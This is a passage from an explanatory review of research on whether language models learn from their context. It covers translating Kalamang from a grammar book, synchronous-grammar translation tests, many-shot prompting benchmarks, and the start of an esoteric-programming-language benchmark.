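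The book limits what a model can achieve. Visser's grammar describes Kalamang for linguists, with little of the step-by-step teaching found in a language course, and MTOB's creators accepted that a model could reach only basic competence from it. A poor score might therefore reflect the book's limits more than the model's. Testing several people who had studied the same grammar would help distinguish the two.

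If a model did well on such a test with the material and badly without it, we could conclude that it had learned enough Kalamang from its context to translate new sentences to a standard that speakers accept. We still couldn't tell whether it had learned from the grammar's explanations or its example sentences.

Petty and colleagues avoid several of these problems by giving up real languages. Their software invents two languages at a time, along with a grammar that describes both. Each rule is a pair, with one half for each language. Their illustration uses English and Japanese:

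- A verb phrase is a verb followed by an object in English, and an object followed by a verb in Japanese.
- "Open" corresponds to *akemasu*.
- "The box" corresponds to *hako wo*.
- "I" corresponds to *watashi wa*.

These rules, together with one that puts the subject first in both languages, turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The model gets the full set of rules and a sentence to translate. The software already has the correct translation, so it can award one point for an exact match and zero otherwise.

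GPT-5 was almost always right on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that Petty and colleagues consider necessary for a human language. It also fell on sentences longer than about 20 words. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving a word untranslated. In all the experiments, chrF++ and similar metrics considerably overstated the translations' accuracy.

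Changing the word order made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy, even when the target language used the very rare object–verb–subject order. Verb endings did matter, and the hardest case was translating from a language whose verbs don't change with the subject into one whose verbs do. Accuracy was highest with the Latin alphabet, lower with Cyrillic and lower still with Hebrew. Kalamang is written in the Latin alphabet, so MTOB is probably easier than a similar test in another script.

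Petty and colleagues conclude that models can translate by following a grammar in their context, at least when the grammar is small. Longer sentences score lower partly because one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each word right 98% of the time, independently, it would translate 90% of five-word sentences perfectly but only 36% of fifty-word ones. Their grammars are much more explicit than Visser's grammar of Kalamang. They state every rule exactly and list a translation for every word, whereas a reader of Visser's grammar has to work out from prose and examples which rules apply to a sentence.

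## Do models use a grammar's explanations or only its example sentences?

A reference grammar contains both prose that states rules, such as "*-at* marks the object", and translated example sentences. A model that translates Kalamang better after reading the grammar could be using either. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. More recent work shows that models can also translate from rules alone if the rules are explicit.

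### Splitting the book

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, the team sorted Visser's grammar into two files. One held the example sentences and translated word pairs, about 18,000 words in all. The other held the remaining 81,000 words, which are mostly grammatical explanations. Gemini 1.5 Flash then translated the same 100 test sentences with different material in its context. The scores are in chrF++:

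| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Cleaned examples, no glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Cleaned examples with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |

When translating into English, Gemini did as well with only the grammar book's examples as with the whole book, so the other four-fifths of the text didn't help. One test sentence means "After planing, I use the panggut to chop the keel." With only the examples, Gemini wrote "After planing, I again cut the keel." With only the explanations, it wrote "Desi is already here and she is asking for a drink."

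For translation into Kalamang, the whole book gave a score 3.6 chrF points higher than the examples alone. Most of this gap disappears if the examples are easier to read. Visser prints many of them with a *gloss*, a line that analyses the sentence piece by piece. Under *bal se sor=at koraru* ("The dog has bitten the fish"), the gloss identifies *sor* as "fish" and *=at* as an object marker. Labelling the Kalamang, the gloss and the English in these examples raised the score to 33.7, only 0.7 below the whole book, with less than a quarter of the text. The paper cites an estimate that more than 90% of people agree that one system is better only when the gap is about 3 points, so 0.7 is negligible.

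The glosses improved scores more than the cleaning did. Without glosses, the cleaned examples scored only 26.6 for translation into Kalamang, though glosses made no real difference for translation into English. A gloss gives the meaning of each word and the function of each ending, so it is itself a small grammatical explanation. The experiment is therefore evidence against the usefulness of the book's prose, but not of grammatical information in general.

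### How much is vocabulary?

Aycock and colleagues also argue that the whole book's remaining advantage comes from its extra words. For each prompt they measured *coverage*, the share of distinct words in the correct translations that appear in the prompt. The whole book covers 45.7% of the Kalamang words in the test, and the examples alone cover 41.4%. Across 17 set-ups, coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English.

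Fitting a line to the published figures for translation into Kalamang reproduces the 84% and gives

chrF++ ≈ 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage in per cent

Going from 41.4% to 45.7% coverage should add 1.6 points by this formula, but the score rose by 3.6. The other two points could easily be noise, because the set-ups' scores typically differ from the regression line by about four points. Two set-ups with the same 46.3% coverage scored 26.6 and 38.9. The higher-scoring one gave the model five examples chosen for each word in the sentence, rather than every example at once. The regression is good evidence that vocabulary matters a lot, but it is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from explanations.

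Coverage is a questionable measure for translation into English because it counts English words, and a long book in English will contain many of the test's English words whether or not it teaches their Kalamang equivalents. The explanations cover 66.3% of those words, almost as many as the examples do, yet translations made with the explanations scored seven points lower.

The explanations beat an empty prompt by 11.6 points into Kalamang and 14.8 into English, but this gain may not come from the rules, because the prose also contains a lot of translated vocabulary. For example, one passage explains that *lenget* ("villager") comes from *leng* ("village") and a suffix, and a model could learn both nouns from it while ignoring the rule. A plain word list with no grammar scored 29.1 into Kalamang, 6.5 points more than the explanations, and 27.9 into English, about the same as the explanations.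 For text with the explanations' coverage, the formula predicts about 27 into Kalamang, well above the 22.6 they scored. Vocabulary is therefore enough to explain the gain from the prose, although this doesn't prove that the model ignored the rules.

### Other languages

The Kalamang test is small, so the team repeated the experiment on Nepali and Paraguayan Guarani, with 1,012 test sentences for each. Gemini could already translate both languages to some extent. The scores for Guarani were:

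| Material in the context | Into Guarani | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Whole grammar | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Examples only | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Explanations only | 19.3 | 34.5 |

The explanations made Guarani translation worse, perhaps because tens of thousands of words of linguistic description distracted the model. In Nepali, all the set-ups scored within about a point of one another. These results are less noisy than those for Kalamang, but they are weaker evidence about learning, because a model that can already translate some Guarani has less to gain from a grammar.

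*Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on translation between English and 16 languages, including Kalamang. It compared a prompt containing dictionary entries and example sentences with one that also contained a grammar book. When translating out of English, adding the book lowered the average score from 30.3 to 26.7 and helped with only three languages. When translating into English, it raised the average from 35.7 to 37.5 and helped with 11. Kalamang's score also fell when translating out of English, from 41.9 to 37.3, and rose when translating into English, from 27.6 to 34.8.

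The largest gain was in translating Natugu, an Oceanic language, into English, where the score rose from 9.9 to 23.7. But for six of the 16 languages, most of which have a lot of text online, GPT-4 Turbo translated into English best with no reference material. Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars are most useful for languages with fewer than a thousand parallel sentences.

That advice may well be right, but it leaves open which part of a grammar is useful, because the books contain both explanations and example sentences. Natugu's 14-point gain could have come entirely from the examples. Many of the books are also old scans with garbled tables and stray page numbers, which makes the prose harder to use.

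### Tasks that ask about grammar

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, since a translation with the right words often scores decently despite mistakes in grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks that depend on grammar more directly. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words rearranged. In the other, it had to write the gloss for a sentence.

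They also tried giving the grammar in a different form. Grambank is a database in which linguists answer the same questions about many languages, such as whether a language has definite or specific articles, which English has and Kalamang lacks. The team turned the answers for both languages into a prompt of about 68,000 words. Because these *typological features* describe how Kalamang works without teaching any of its vocabulary, they were useless for translation on their own. Adding them to the book's examples raised the translation scores by about half a point.

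On the sentence-choice task, the examples beat the explanations by up to 18 percentage points. Adding the typological features to the examples gained up to three more. The results for glossing were similar:

| Material in the context | Word parts glossed correctly | Whole words glossed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grammar | 40.1% | 31.5% |
| Examples only | 45.4% | 42.1% |
| Explanations only | 21.0% | 8.8% |
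| Examples and typological features | 46.1% | 40.9% |

The paper concludes that models can use grammatical information if the task calls for it and the information is in a useful form, but the evidence for this is thin. Three percentage points is about three sentences in a test of 100. The glossing test has only 447 words, so a gain of 0.7 points is a few word parts, and accuracy on whole words fell. The negative result for the explanations is more convincing, because adding them to the examples made glossing worse even though the task is about grammar and the explanations discuss those same examples.

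### Finding a rule and applying it

A model might not benefit from a grammar rule because it can't find the rule in a long book or because it can't apply it. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant studies from 2025. Pei and others found that grammatical information did not improve translation of Manchu, a language of north-east China, and that prompting the model to reason step by step made translation worse. Zhang and others paired individual rules with sentences that illustrate them. They found that retrieving the right rule was a bottleneck, but that models also struggled to apply complex rules.

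The paired rules of Petty and colleagues, known as a *synchronous grammar*, test rule-following on its own. The small grammar below uses a real Kalamang sentence from Visser's book:

| Rule | English half | Kalamang half |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentence → | Subject Predicate | Subject *se* Predicate |
| 2. Predicate → | Verb Object | Object Verb |
| 3. Subject → | the dog | *bal* |
| 4. Object → | the fish | *sorat* |
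| 5. Verb → | has bitten | *koraru* |

To translate "the dog has bitten the fish", the model works out which rules produce the English and follows their other halves:

1. Rule 1 splits the English into a subject, "the dog", and a predicate, "has bitten the fish". The Kalamang will be Subject *se* Predicate.
2. Rule 2 splits the predicate into a verb and an object, and reverses them in Kalamang. This gives Subject *se* Object Verb.
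3. Rules 3 to 5 supply the words: *bal se sorat koraru*.

### How well models follow explicit rules

The models received only the rules and a sentence, with no example translations. In the main experiment, the source language had English word order and the target language put the verb last. The table shows the percentage of translations that were exactly right, followed by the chrF++ score:

| Number of rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 12B |
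|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% / 99.8 | 98% / 99.7 | 0% / 76.5 |
| 837 | 91% / 99.2 | 58% / 94.0 | 0% / 22.7 |
| 4,037 | 75% / 97.0 | 8% / 65.3 | 0% / 15.7 |
| 8,037 | 49% / 90.9 | 1% / 44.3 | – |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini can translate from a small grammar without examples. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, never produced a fully correct translation, although its chrF++ score with 57 rules would be excellent on MTOB. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 mini scored 44.3 but got almost every sentence wrong. Overlap scores can't be compared directly between invented and real languages, because a real sentence usually has several good translations. But these results are a reason to doubt that translations with a chrF++ score in the forties, like the best ones for Kalamang in Aycock and colleagues' experiments, are mostly correct.

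The larger grammars mainly test vocabulary. Petty and colleagues print a complete 57-rule grammar, in which 26 rules describe sentence structure and 31 supply words. The larger grammars appear to add only more words, so the drop from 97% to 49% probably occurs because the right word is harder to find in a list of thousands, not because the grammar is more complicated. This would also explain why choosing the wrong word was such a common error.

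Sentence length had a smaller effect. GPT-5 got 95% of the shortest sentences (about five words) right and 73% of the longest (about 37 words). The precise figures shouldn't carry much weight, because GPT-5 got 49% right with about 8,000 rules in one experiment but only 21% in another with the same word orders and script.

A difference in word order between the two languages hardly affected GPT-5's translations, but weaker models did much worse. With 46 rules, GPT-5 nano translated 89% of sentences correctly when the languages had the same word order, and only 12% when the target language put the verb last. It still chose exactly the right set of words for 80% of the verb-last sentences. Gemma 3 12B fell from 37% to zero, though it found all the right words for 41% of the sentences. These models could use the word pairs but mostly failed to apply the rule for ordering the words. Gemini 1.5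 Flash seems to have done something similar with the Kalamang grammar.

The results for verb endings are harder to trust. With 25 rules, GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time if neither language changed its verbs to match the subject, but only 40% to 45% if one or both did. It is odd that a model that did so well with hundreds of rules failed so often with such a small grammar. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also had identical scores at each of the four smallest grammar sizes when translating from a language with such endings into one without them. Models of different strength rarely fail equally often by chance. Some of these questions may have more than one defensible answer, in which case the drop in accuracy overstates the difficulty.

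In the tests of different scripts, GPT-5 scored zero when writing Hebrew with vowel marks. The grammar was the same across scripts, so it doesn't explain the failure. Petty and colleagues suggest that models have trouble reproducing unfamiliar character sequences. A score of zero even on the shortest sentences could also have a technical cause. Computers can store the same marked letter in more than one way, and an exact-match test may count these versions as different.

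### Giving the model the analysis

Real grammars are vaguer than synchronous ones, and a reader has to analyse a sentence before knowing which rules apply to it. Pei and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt supplies this analysis. They used Xibe, a close relative of Manchu with about 30,000 speakers, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000. Linguists have labelled the words in a collection of sentences in each language and marked how the words in a sentence depend on one another.

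Software turned these labels into a *reasoning trace*, written steps that build up the meaning of a sentence from its smallest phrases. For "the old man saw a dog", a trace would first attach "the" and "old" to "man" and "a" to "dog", then attach both phrases to "saw". Each step states the relevant grammar rules and leaves blanks for the meanings, which the model fills in before translating the whole sentence.

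The comparison prompt had the same dictionary entries and the same rules, but as a plain list. Both prompts contained only rules relevant to the sentence, so the model never had to search a book for them. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared each English translation with a reference and rated it from 0 to 100:

| Model | Chintang, list of rules | Chintang, trace | Xibe, list of rules | Xibe, trace |
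|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.2 | 65.1 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.9 | 52.0 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 31.8 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 39.5 |

The traces helped a lot with Chintang and modestly with Xibe, except for the smallest model. Ratings by a language model can be unreliable, but chrF scores mostly rose too, for example from 31.6 to 36.5 for Gemma 4 31B on Chintang.

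Pei and colleagues attribute the gain to organising the same grammatical information into steps. Unlike a list of rules, though, a trace also shows which words belong together and what role each one plays. Some of the gain must come from having a linguist's correct analysis of the sentence to be translated. Few languages have such analyses, and they are never available for new sentences.

The models did not learn to produce good analyses themselves. After fine-tuning on completed traces, Qwen3 8B wrote its own traces in the right format but often misread the structure of the sentence. Its rating on Chintang was 26.4, compared with 45.6 when the prompt contained a reliable trace, and further training with reinforcement learning did not help. This suggests that the main difficulty is recognising the structure of the sentence, a step between finding a rule and applying it.

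### How far the two sides disagree

Aycock and colleagues tested whether a book's prose helps a model that already has the book's examples. Petty and colleagues left out examples and tested whether a model can translate from exact rules and a complete vocabulary. They present their results as contradicting those of Aycock and colleagues, but a model could translate from such rules and still get nothing from Visser's prose. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show how rules and examples work together.

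The two sides disagree about how far to generalise. The conclusion that models can't make good use of grammatical descriptions without examples is too broad, given what GPT-5 can do. But Aycock and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence that models use explanations effectively *for translation*, and they explicitly say their results don't show that models can't understand books.

The models were also very different. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and GPT-5 is a stronger one from 2025 that reasons before it answers. The prompts widened this difference. Aycock and colleagues told Gemini to put its translation on the first line, with no text before it, while Petty and colleagues invited their models to write out intermediate steps. Applying a rule takes more steps than copying a pattern from a similar sentence, so telling a model to answer immediately probably favours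 the examples over the explanations. More reasoning isn't always better, though, as the Manchu study shows.

A better test would give a recent model the same examples in every prompt and change only the explanations. One version would state a rule correctly and another would state it wrongly, for instance by saying that a suffix marks the subject when it marks the object. The examples would have to fit both versions, and the translations of the test sentences would have to depend on the rule. If the model's translations changed with the rule, it would be using the explanation. None of these studies ran that test, so for real grammar books the best evidence still suggests that models rely on the examples, though it comes mostly from models that are now two years old.

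## What do hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt teach?

Most of what Gemini 1.5 Flash gained from the Kalamang grammar came from the example sentences. *Many-shot prompting* omits the explanations and puts hundreds or thousands of solved examples in the context. Scores often rise a lot with more examples. On classification tasks, most of the rise seems to come from having a similar example to copy. On mathematics, the gains are less reliable, and much of the gain can remain even when the worked solutions belong to a different problem.

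### Reading a learning curve

Researchers draw a many-shot learning curve by keeping the test questions fixed, giving the model more and more solved examples, and plotting its score against the number of examples. In ManyICLBench, a benchmark by Zou and colleagues, the prompts range from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each longer prompt keeps the examples from the shorter one and adds new ones. The longest has room for 5,386 labelled messages from bank customers or 220 news articles with summaries.

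Higher accuracy with more examples shows that the extra examples helped, but not how. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. The same team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, a set of customer requests with 151 possible labels, so a prompt with 50 examples leaves at least 101 labels unseen. Accuracy rose at first and levelled off fairly early. Part of the rise came from the models inventing fewer labels because they had learned the list of permitted answers, which is useful but isn't much of a skill.

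The number of labels also affects how soon performance levels off as examples are added. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, found that tasks with two labels gained little beyond 16 to 32 examples, while tasks with more labels were still improving at 128.

A flat curve can mean that the model already has the skill, that it learned all it could from the first few examples, or that it can't learn the task at all. The no-material baseline helps to tell these apart, because a model that already has the skill will also score well with no examples.

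A falling curve is more surprising, since the longer prompt contains everything in the shorter one. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports curves that rise and then decline, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. The usual explanation is that models have trouble using very long prompts. But the decline isn't inevitable, since on nearly every dataset the Llama 2 experiments found no significant drop.

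In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to tasks beyond classification. More examples generally improved the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the main model they used, but *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites their work as evidence that the longest prompt doesn't always give the best result.

### How copying can look like learning

Imagine a dial whose needle can stop anywhere. The dial has ten equal sectors, labelled alternately *dax* and *wug*. Each example in the prompt gives a random position and its label, and each question asks for the label of a new random position. A simple program answers by finding the example closest to the new position and copying its label. Its expected accuracy is:

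| Examples in the prompt | Using all the examples | With the closest tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 43% |
| 100 | 95% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 50% |

The program never learns that the dial has sectors, even though the middle column looks like a typical learning curve. It succeeds because a prompt with 1,000 examples nearly always includes one very close to the needle. In the last column, the experimenter controls for this by deleting the closest 10% of examples for each question, and the program does no better than a coin toss. Someone who had noticed that the sectors are equal and alternate could fill in the missing stretch from the rest of the dial, and with 100 or more examples would still get almost every question right.

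Zou and colleagues' deletion test is this control. On two sets of customer messages, deleting the most similar tenth of the examples markedly lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B at every prompt length. The team also tried keeping only that tenth. The models did almost as well as with the full prompt, with no real difference at 64,000 tokens, so the other nine-tenths of the examples were adding very little.

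Deleting similar examples can also remove a label from the prompt entirely, which would hurt any learner. The team therefore also tested replacing the similar examples with the least similar ones that had the same labels. Classification still depended on similar examples more than other tasks did.

The Llama 2 experiments in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* tested the effect of choosing helpful examples instead of deleting them. They used BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. On Banking-77, the bank messages that ManyICLBench also uses, a single example chosen this way beat a random one by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples the advantage was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random set that large already contains good matches. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) similarly found across 18 datasets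 that, with a long context window, the main difficulty is collecting enough examples rather than choosing among them.

The Llama 2 team also restricted *attention*, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its context. Each example could draw only on its neighbours and on the block of examples at the start of the prompt, while the test question could still draw on everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77. It apparently doesn't need to compare distant examples with one another as it reads them, as one would expect if it were mainly looking for a match. This result isn't conclusive, and the deletion experiments are better evidence, because here the model could still combine information from many examples when it reaches the question.

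### How ManyICLBench divides its tasks

Zou and colleagues turned their deletion test into a measure called the *sample learning ratio*. At each of seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, they divide the score after deleting the least similar tenth of the examples by the score after deleting the most similar tenth. The ratio for a task is the average of the seven results:

SLR = (1/7) × Σ [S(least similar deleted) / S(most similar deleted)]

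If a model scores 75 without the least similar examples and 60 without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 75/60 = 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the model scores the same whichever tenth is missing.

ManyICLBench has five *similar-sample* tasks, with high ratios, and 11 *all-sample* tasks, with ratios near 1. Four of the similar-sample tasks involve classification, such as sorting bank messages or identifying how two people in a dialogue are related. The fifth is to identify the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. The all-sample tasks include mathematics, news summaries, science questions and puzzles such as closing a sequence of brackets.

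Zou and colleagues tested 12 models. These are the average scores of four of them at different prompt lengths, in tokens:

| Model | Kind of task | 1,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
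| Mistral Large | Similar-sample | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| | All-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Similar-sample | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| | All-sample | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

On similar-sample tasks, the best models kept their gains up to 64,000 tokens. On all-sample tasks, the paper concludes that many models' scores drop significantly at only 16,000 tokens. This somewhat overstates the decline. Mistral Nemo and two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored three to five points lower at 16,000 tokens than at 1,000, but at least half of the 12 models did about as well or better. Much larger drops came later, with Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large losing about two-thirds or more of their scores by 128,000 tokens.

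Those drops have little to do with learning. At 128,000 tokens, Llama repeated itself in loops. It also answered that there are 42 ways to choose two things from nine, though it had correctly worked out 36 with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama's developers trained it on too few long texts.

A bigger problem is that a ratio near 1 has two possible explanations. The model could be learning a little from every example, as the name "all-sample" suggests, or it could be ignoring the examples, so that it makes no difference which ones are missing. Qwen2 72B's score on these tasks stays within about three points from 1,000 tokens to 128,000, so it can't be learning much from the extra examples. Zou and colleagues compared prompts full of new examples with prompts that repeated the same ones, and found that the new examples helped little on some all-sample tasks. A task that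 requires all the examples should have both a ratio near 1 and scores that rise as examples are added. Summarisation comes closest, because most models kept improving at it, though more and more slowly.

### LongICLBench and the limits of lookup

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only tasks with many labels, on the theory that a model has to read the whole prompt to find out what the labels are. Its six datasets have 28 to 174 labels each. One "round" of examples shows each label once, and the longest prompts have five rounds. The table gives percentage accuracy on the bank messages (77 labels) and on Discovery (174 labels), where the model has to supply the word or phrase that links two sentences.

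| Model | Bank messages, 1 round | Bank messages, 5 rounds | Discovery, 1 round | Discovery, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 71.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 | 70.4 | 14.0 | 2.8 |

Random guessing on Discovery would score about 0.6%. A fine-tuned model scored 87.4%, so the task can be learned from enough data. Li and colleagues take the prompted models' result as evidence that models can't yet understand long, information-rich prompts.

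*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* disputes this kind of evidence because models also do badly with short prompts on the LongICLBench tasks that don't benefit from longer ones. On Discovery, most models scored close to zero after a single round, so their scores could hardly fall and don't reveal much about the effect of adding examples. Looking up similar examples may also be useless for this task, because a word like "however" can link sentences about any subject, and the example with the most similar sentences needn't contain the right linking word. Bank messages that share words, by contrast, usually share a purpose.

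Both teams found that scores depend heavily on how the examples are arranged. Li and colleagues grouped the examples by label in a task on relations between people and organisations. With three examples per label, GPT-4 Turbo lost 20.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 22.3. Grouping 1,169 examples in the same way lowered the score of a version of Llama 2 on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points, although random reshuffling had less effect in long prompts than in short ones. A model that had learned what the categories mean would score the same in any order, so a many-shot score from one arrangement can be misleading.

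### Labels that contradict what the model expects

In a *flipped-label* task, every example follows a consistent rule that reverses the usual labels, such as labelling good news "negative". This makes the test harder, because a model that recognises the task but ignores the labels in the prompt will get the answer wrong. A model can still answer correctly by copying the label of a similar example, so the test doesn't rule out lookup.

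Agarwal and colleagues tested flipped labels on sentences about finance. According to *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), they found that many-shot prompting can reduce biases from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used the same test and found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona. This is a good reason to run the test with hundreds of examples, because a model that appears unable to overcome its pretraining biases may just need more examples.

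Other results conflict. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including two with only about 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) flipped the answers to a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and in-context learning alone did very badly, while fine-tuning did much better. The flipped answers may be harder to learn on this puzzle because the model first has to follow the steps correctly, so each example shows the reversal less clearly.

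Success at flipping labels also requires little learning, because the model can do the task in the usual way and learn only to swap the answer at the end.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model only examples, from which it has to infer the new rule. Qwen2.5 7B scored 19.0% with no examples, 29.1% with eight and 34.7% with 64, a gain of nearly 16 points that still left about two-thirds of its answers wrong. A version with 1.5 billion weights gained only two points. Llama 3 8B improved to 32.7%, then fell sharply after 128 examples.

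The score of the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 19.6% to 25.3% with eight examples, then fell to 20.4% with 64. Perhaps extra training in ordinary arithmetic made it harder for the model to ignore its usual rules, though a single model is weak evidence for that.

### What worked solutions add

According to Zou and colleagues, more examples help with mathematics only if they include step-by-step solutions and the model is strong. Because such solutions take people a long time to write, Agarwal and colleagues had the model write them. In this method, called *reinforced in-context learning*, the model attempts each training question several times, and the researchers keep only the solutions that reach the known correct answer. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that the method outperformed ordinary examples across a broad range of prompt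 sizes in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) found that such solutions mislead the model and lower its scores. It proposes keeping only solutions that still give correct results under further tests.

Correctness may matter less than this suggests. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared solutions that came with mathematics datasets, solutions from a stronger model, and the test model's own solutions. The model's own solutions worked best, even when the researchers used only those with wrong final answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Chung and colleagues think a model finds its own solutions easier to understand. Its own solutions may also just do less harm, if unfamiliar ones draw it away from its usual reasoning. Either way, a model's own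 solutions can hardly contain a method it could not produce.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried prompts with questions but no solutions. These questions show the model what kind of problem to expect but give it no answers to learn from. If the score rises, it is most likely because the questions cue skills the model already has.

Chung and colleagues tested whether models use the steps in a worked solution. They took a prompt of geometry problems and replaced every solution with the solution to the first problem, leaving the questions and final answers as they were. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

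| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Matching | 57.62 | 67.01 | 9.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mismatched | 57.62 | 65.76 | 8.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | Matching | 66.17 | 73.07 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3 14B | Mismatched | 67.01 | 70.56 | 3.55 |

The paper treats the lower scores in the mismatched rows at 128 examples as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures, but the table supports the opposite view at least as well. With useless solutions, the smaller model kept 87% of its gain and the larger one kept about half. The percentages fit a test of 479 problems, so the differences at 128 examples would be only six and twelve problems. The models plausibly learned something from the steps, but most of the smaller model's improvement must have come from something else.

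Lookup doesn't seem to be that source. When Chung and colleagues filled the prompt with the questions most similar to the test question, models did better on bank messages but worse on questions about detective stories and on mathematics, where two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods.

### Newer models

Chung and colleagues found that adding worked solutions often made models worse if they hadn't been trained to reason at length before answering. Models with that training generally improved. Their individual results are more mixed, as these scores show:

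| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did no better at geometry with eight times as many examples. Its score on detective stories rose steadily, but the percentages fit a test of 154 questions, so the whole rise is about eight more correct answers. The table has no score for prompts without examples, so it doesn't show how much the first 16 helped.

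Reordering the examples sometimes affected scores more than adding examples did. Chung and colleagues used a numerical measure of how the content changes to order their geometry examples so that each led smoothly to the next. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0 to 81.2 with 16 examples but made almost no difference with 128. In mathematics, random changes in order made scores vary more in long prompts than in short ones, the reverse of the pattern in classification.

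*MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested much longer lists, using tasks in which the model predicts a category from a row of data. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5 mini by about 4.7% and o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, by only 1.8%. The paper's own model, which had extra training in learning from such lists, improved by more than 15% and kept improving up to 1,024 examples. General-purpose models may therefore gain little from long lists partly because they had little practice using such lists in training.

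## Can models apply a rule system they have just read?

Some benchmarks put the complete rules of a system in the prompt and test whether a model can apply them. Results depend heavily on whether the model can check its work. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, solved 2 of 80 problems in an obscure programming language when it had to answer immediately, and 79 when it could run code.

When a test gives the model all the information it needs, a wrong answer can't be due to gaps in the material, such as too few examples in a puzzle or a word missing from a grammar book. Petty and colleagues' translation tests with formal grammars are of this kind, as is one category of CL-bench.

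### A language with eight instructions

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, test models on five *esoteric* programming languages, which their inventors designed as challenges or jokes. One of them, Brainfuck, works on a row of cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at zero, and a pointer marks the current cell. The whole language consists of eight instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
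|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `,` | Read one character of input into the current cell |
| `.` | Print the current cell as a character |
| `[` | If the current cell is zero, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell isn't zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

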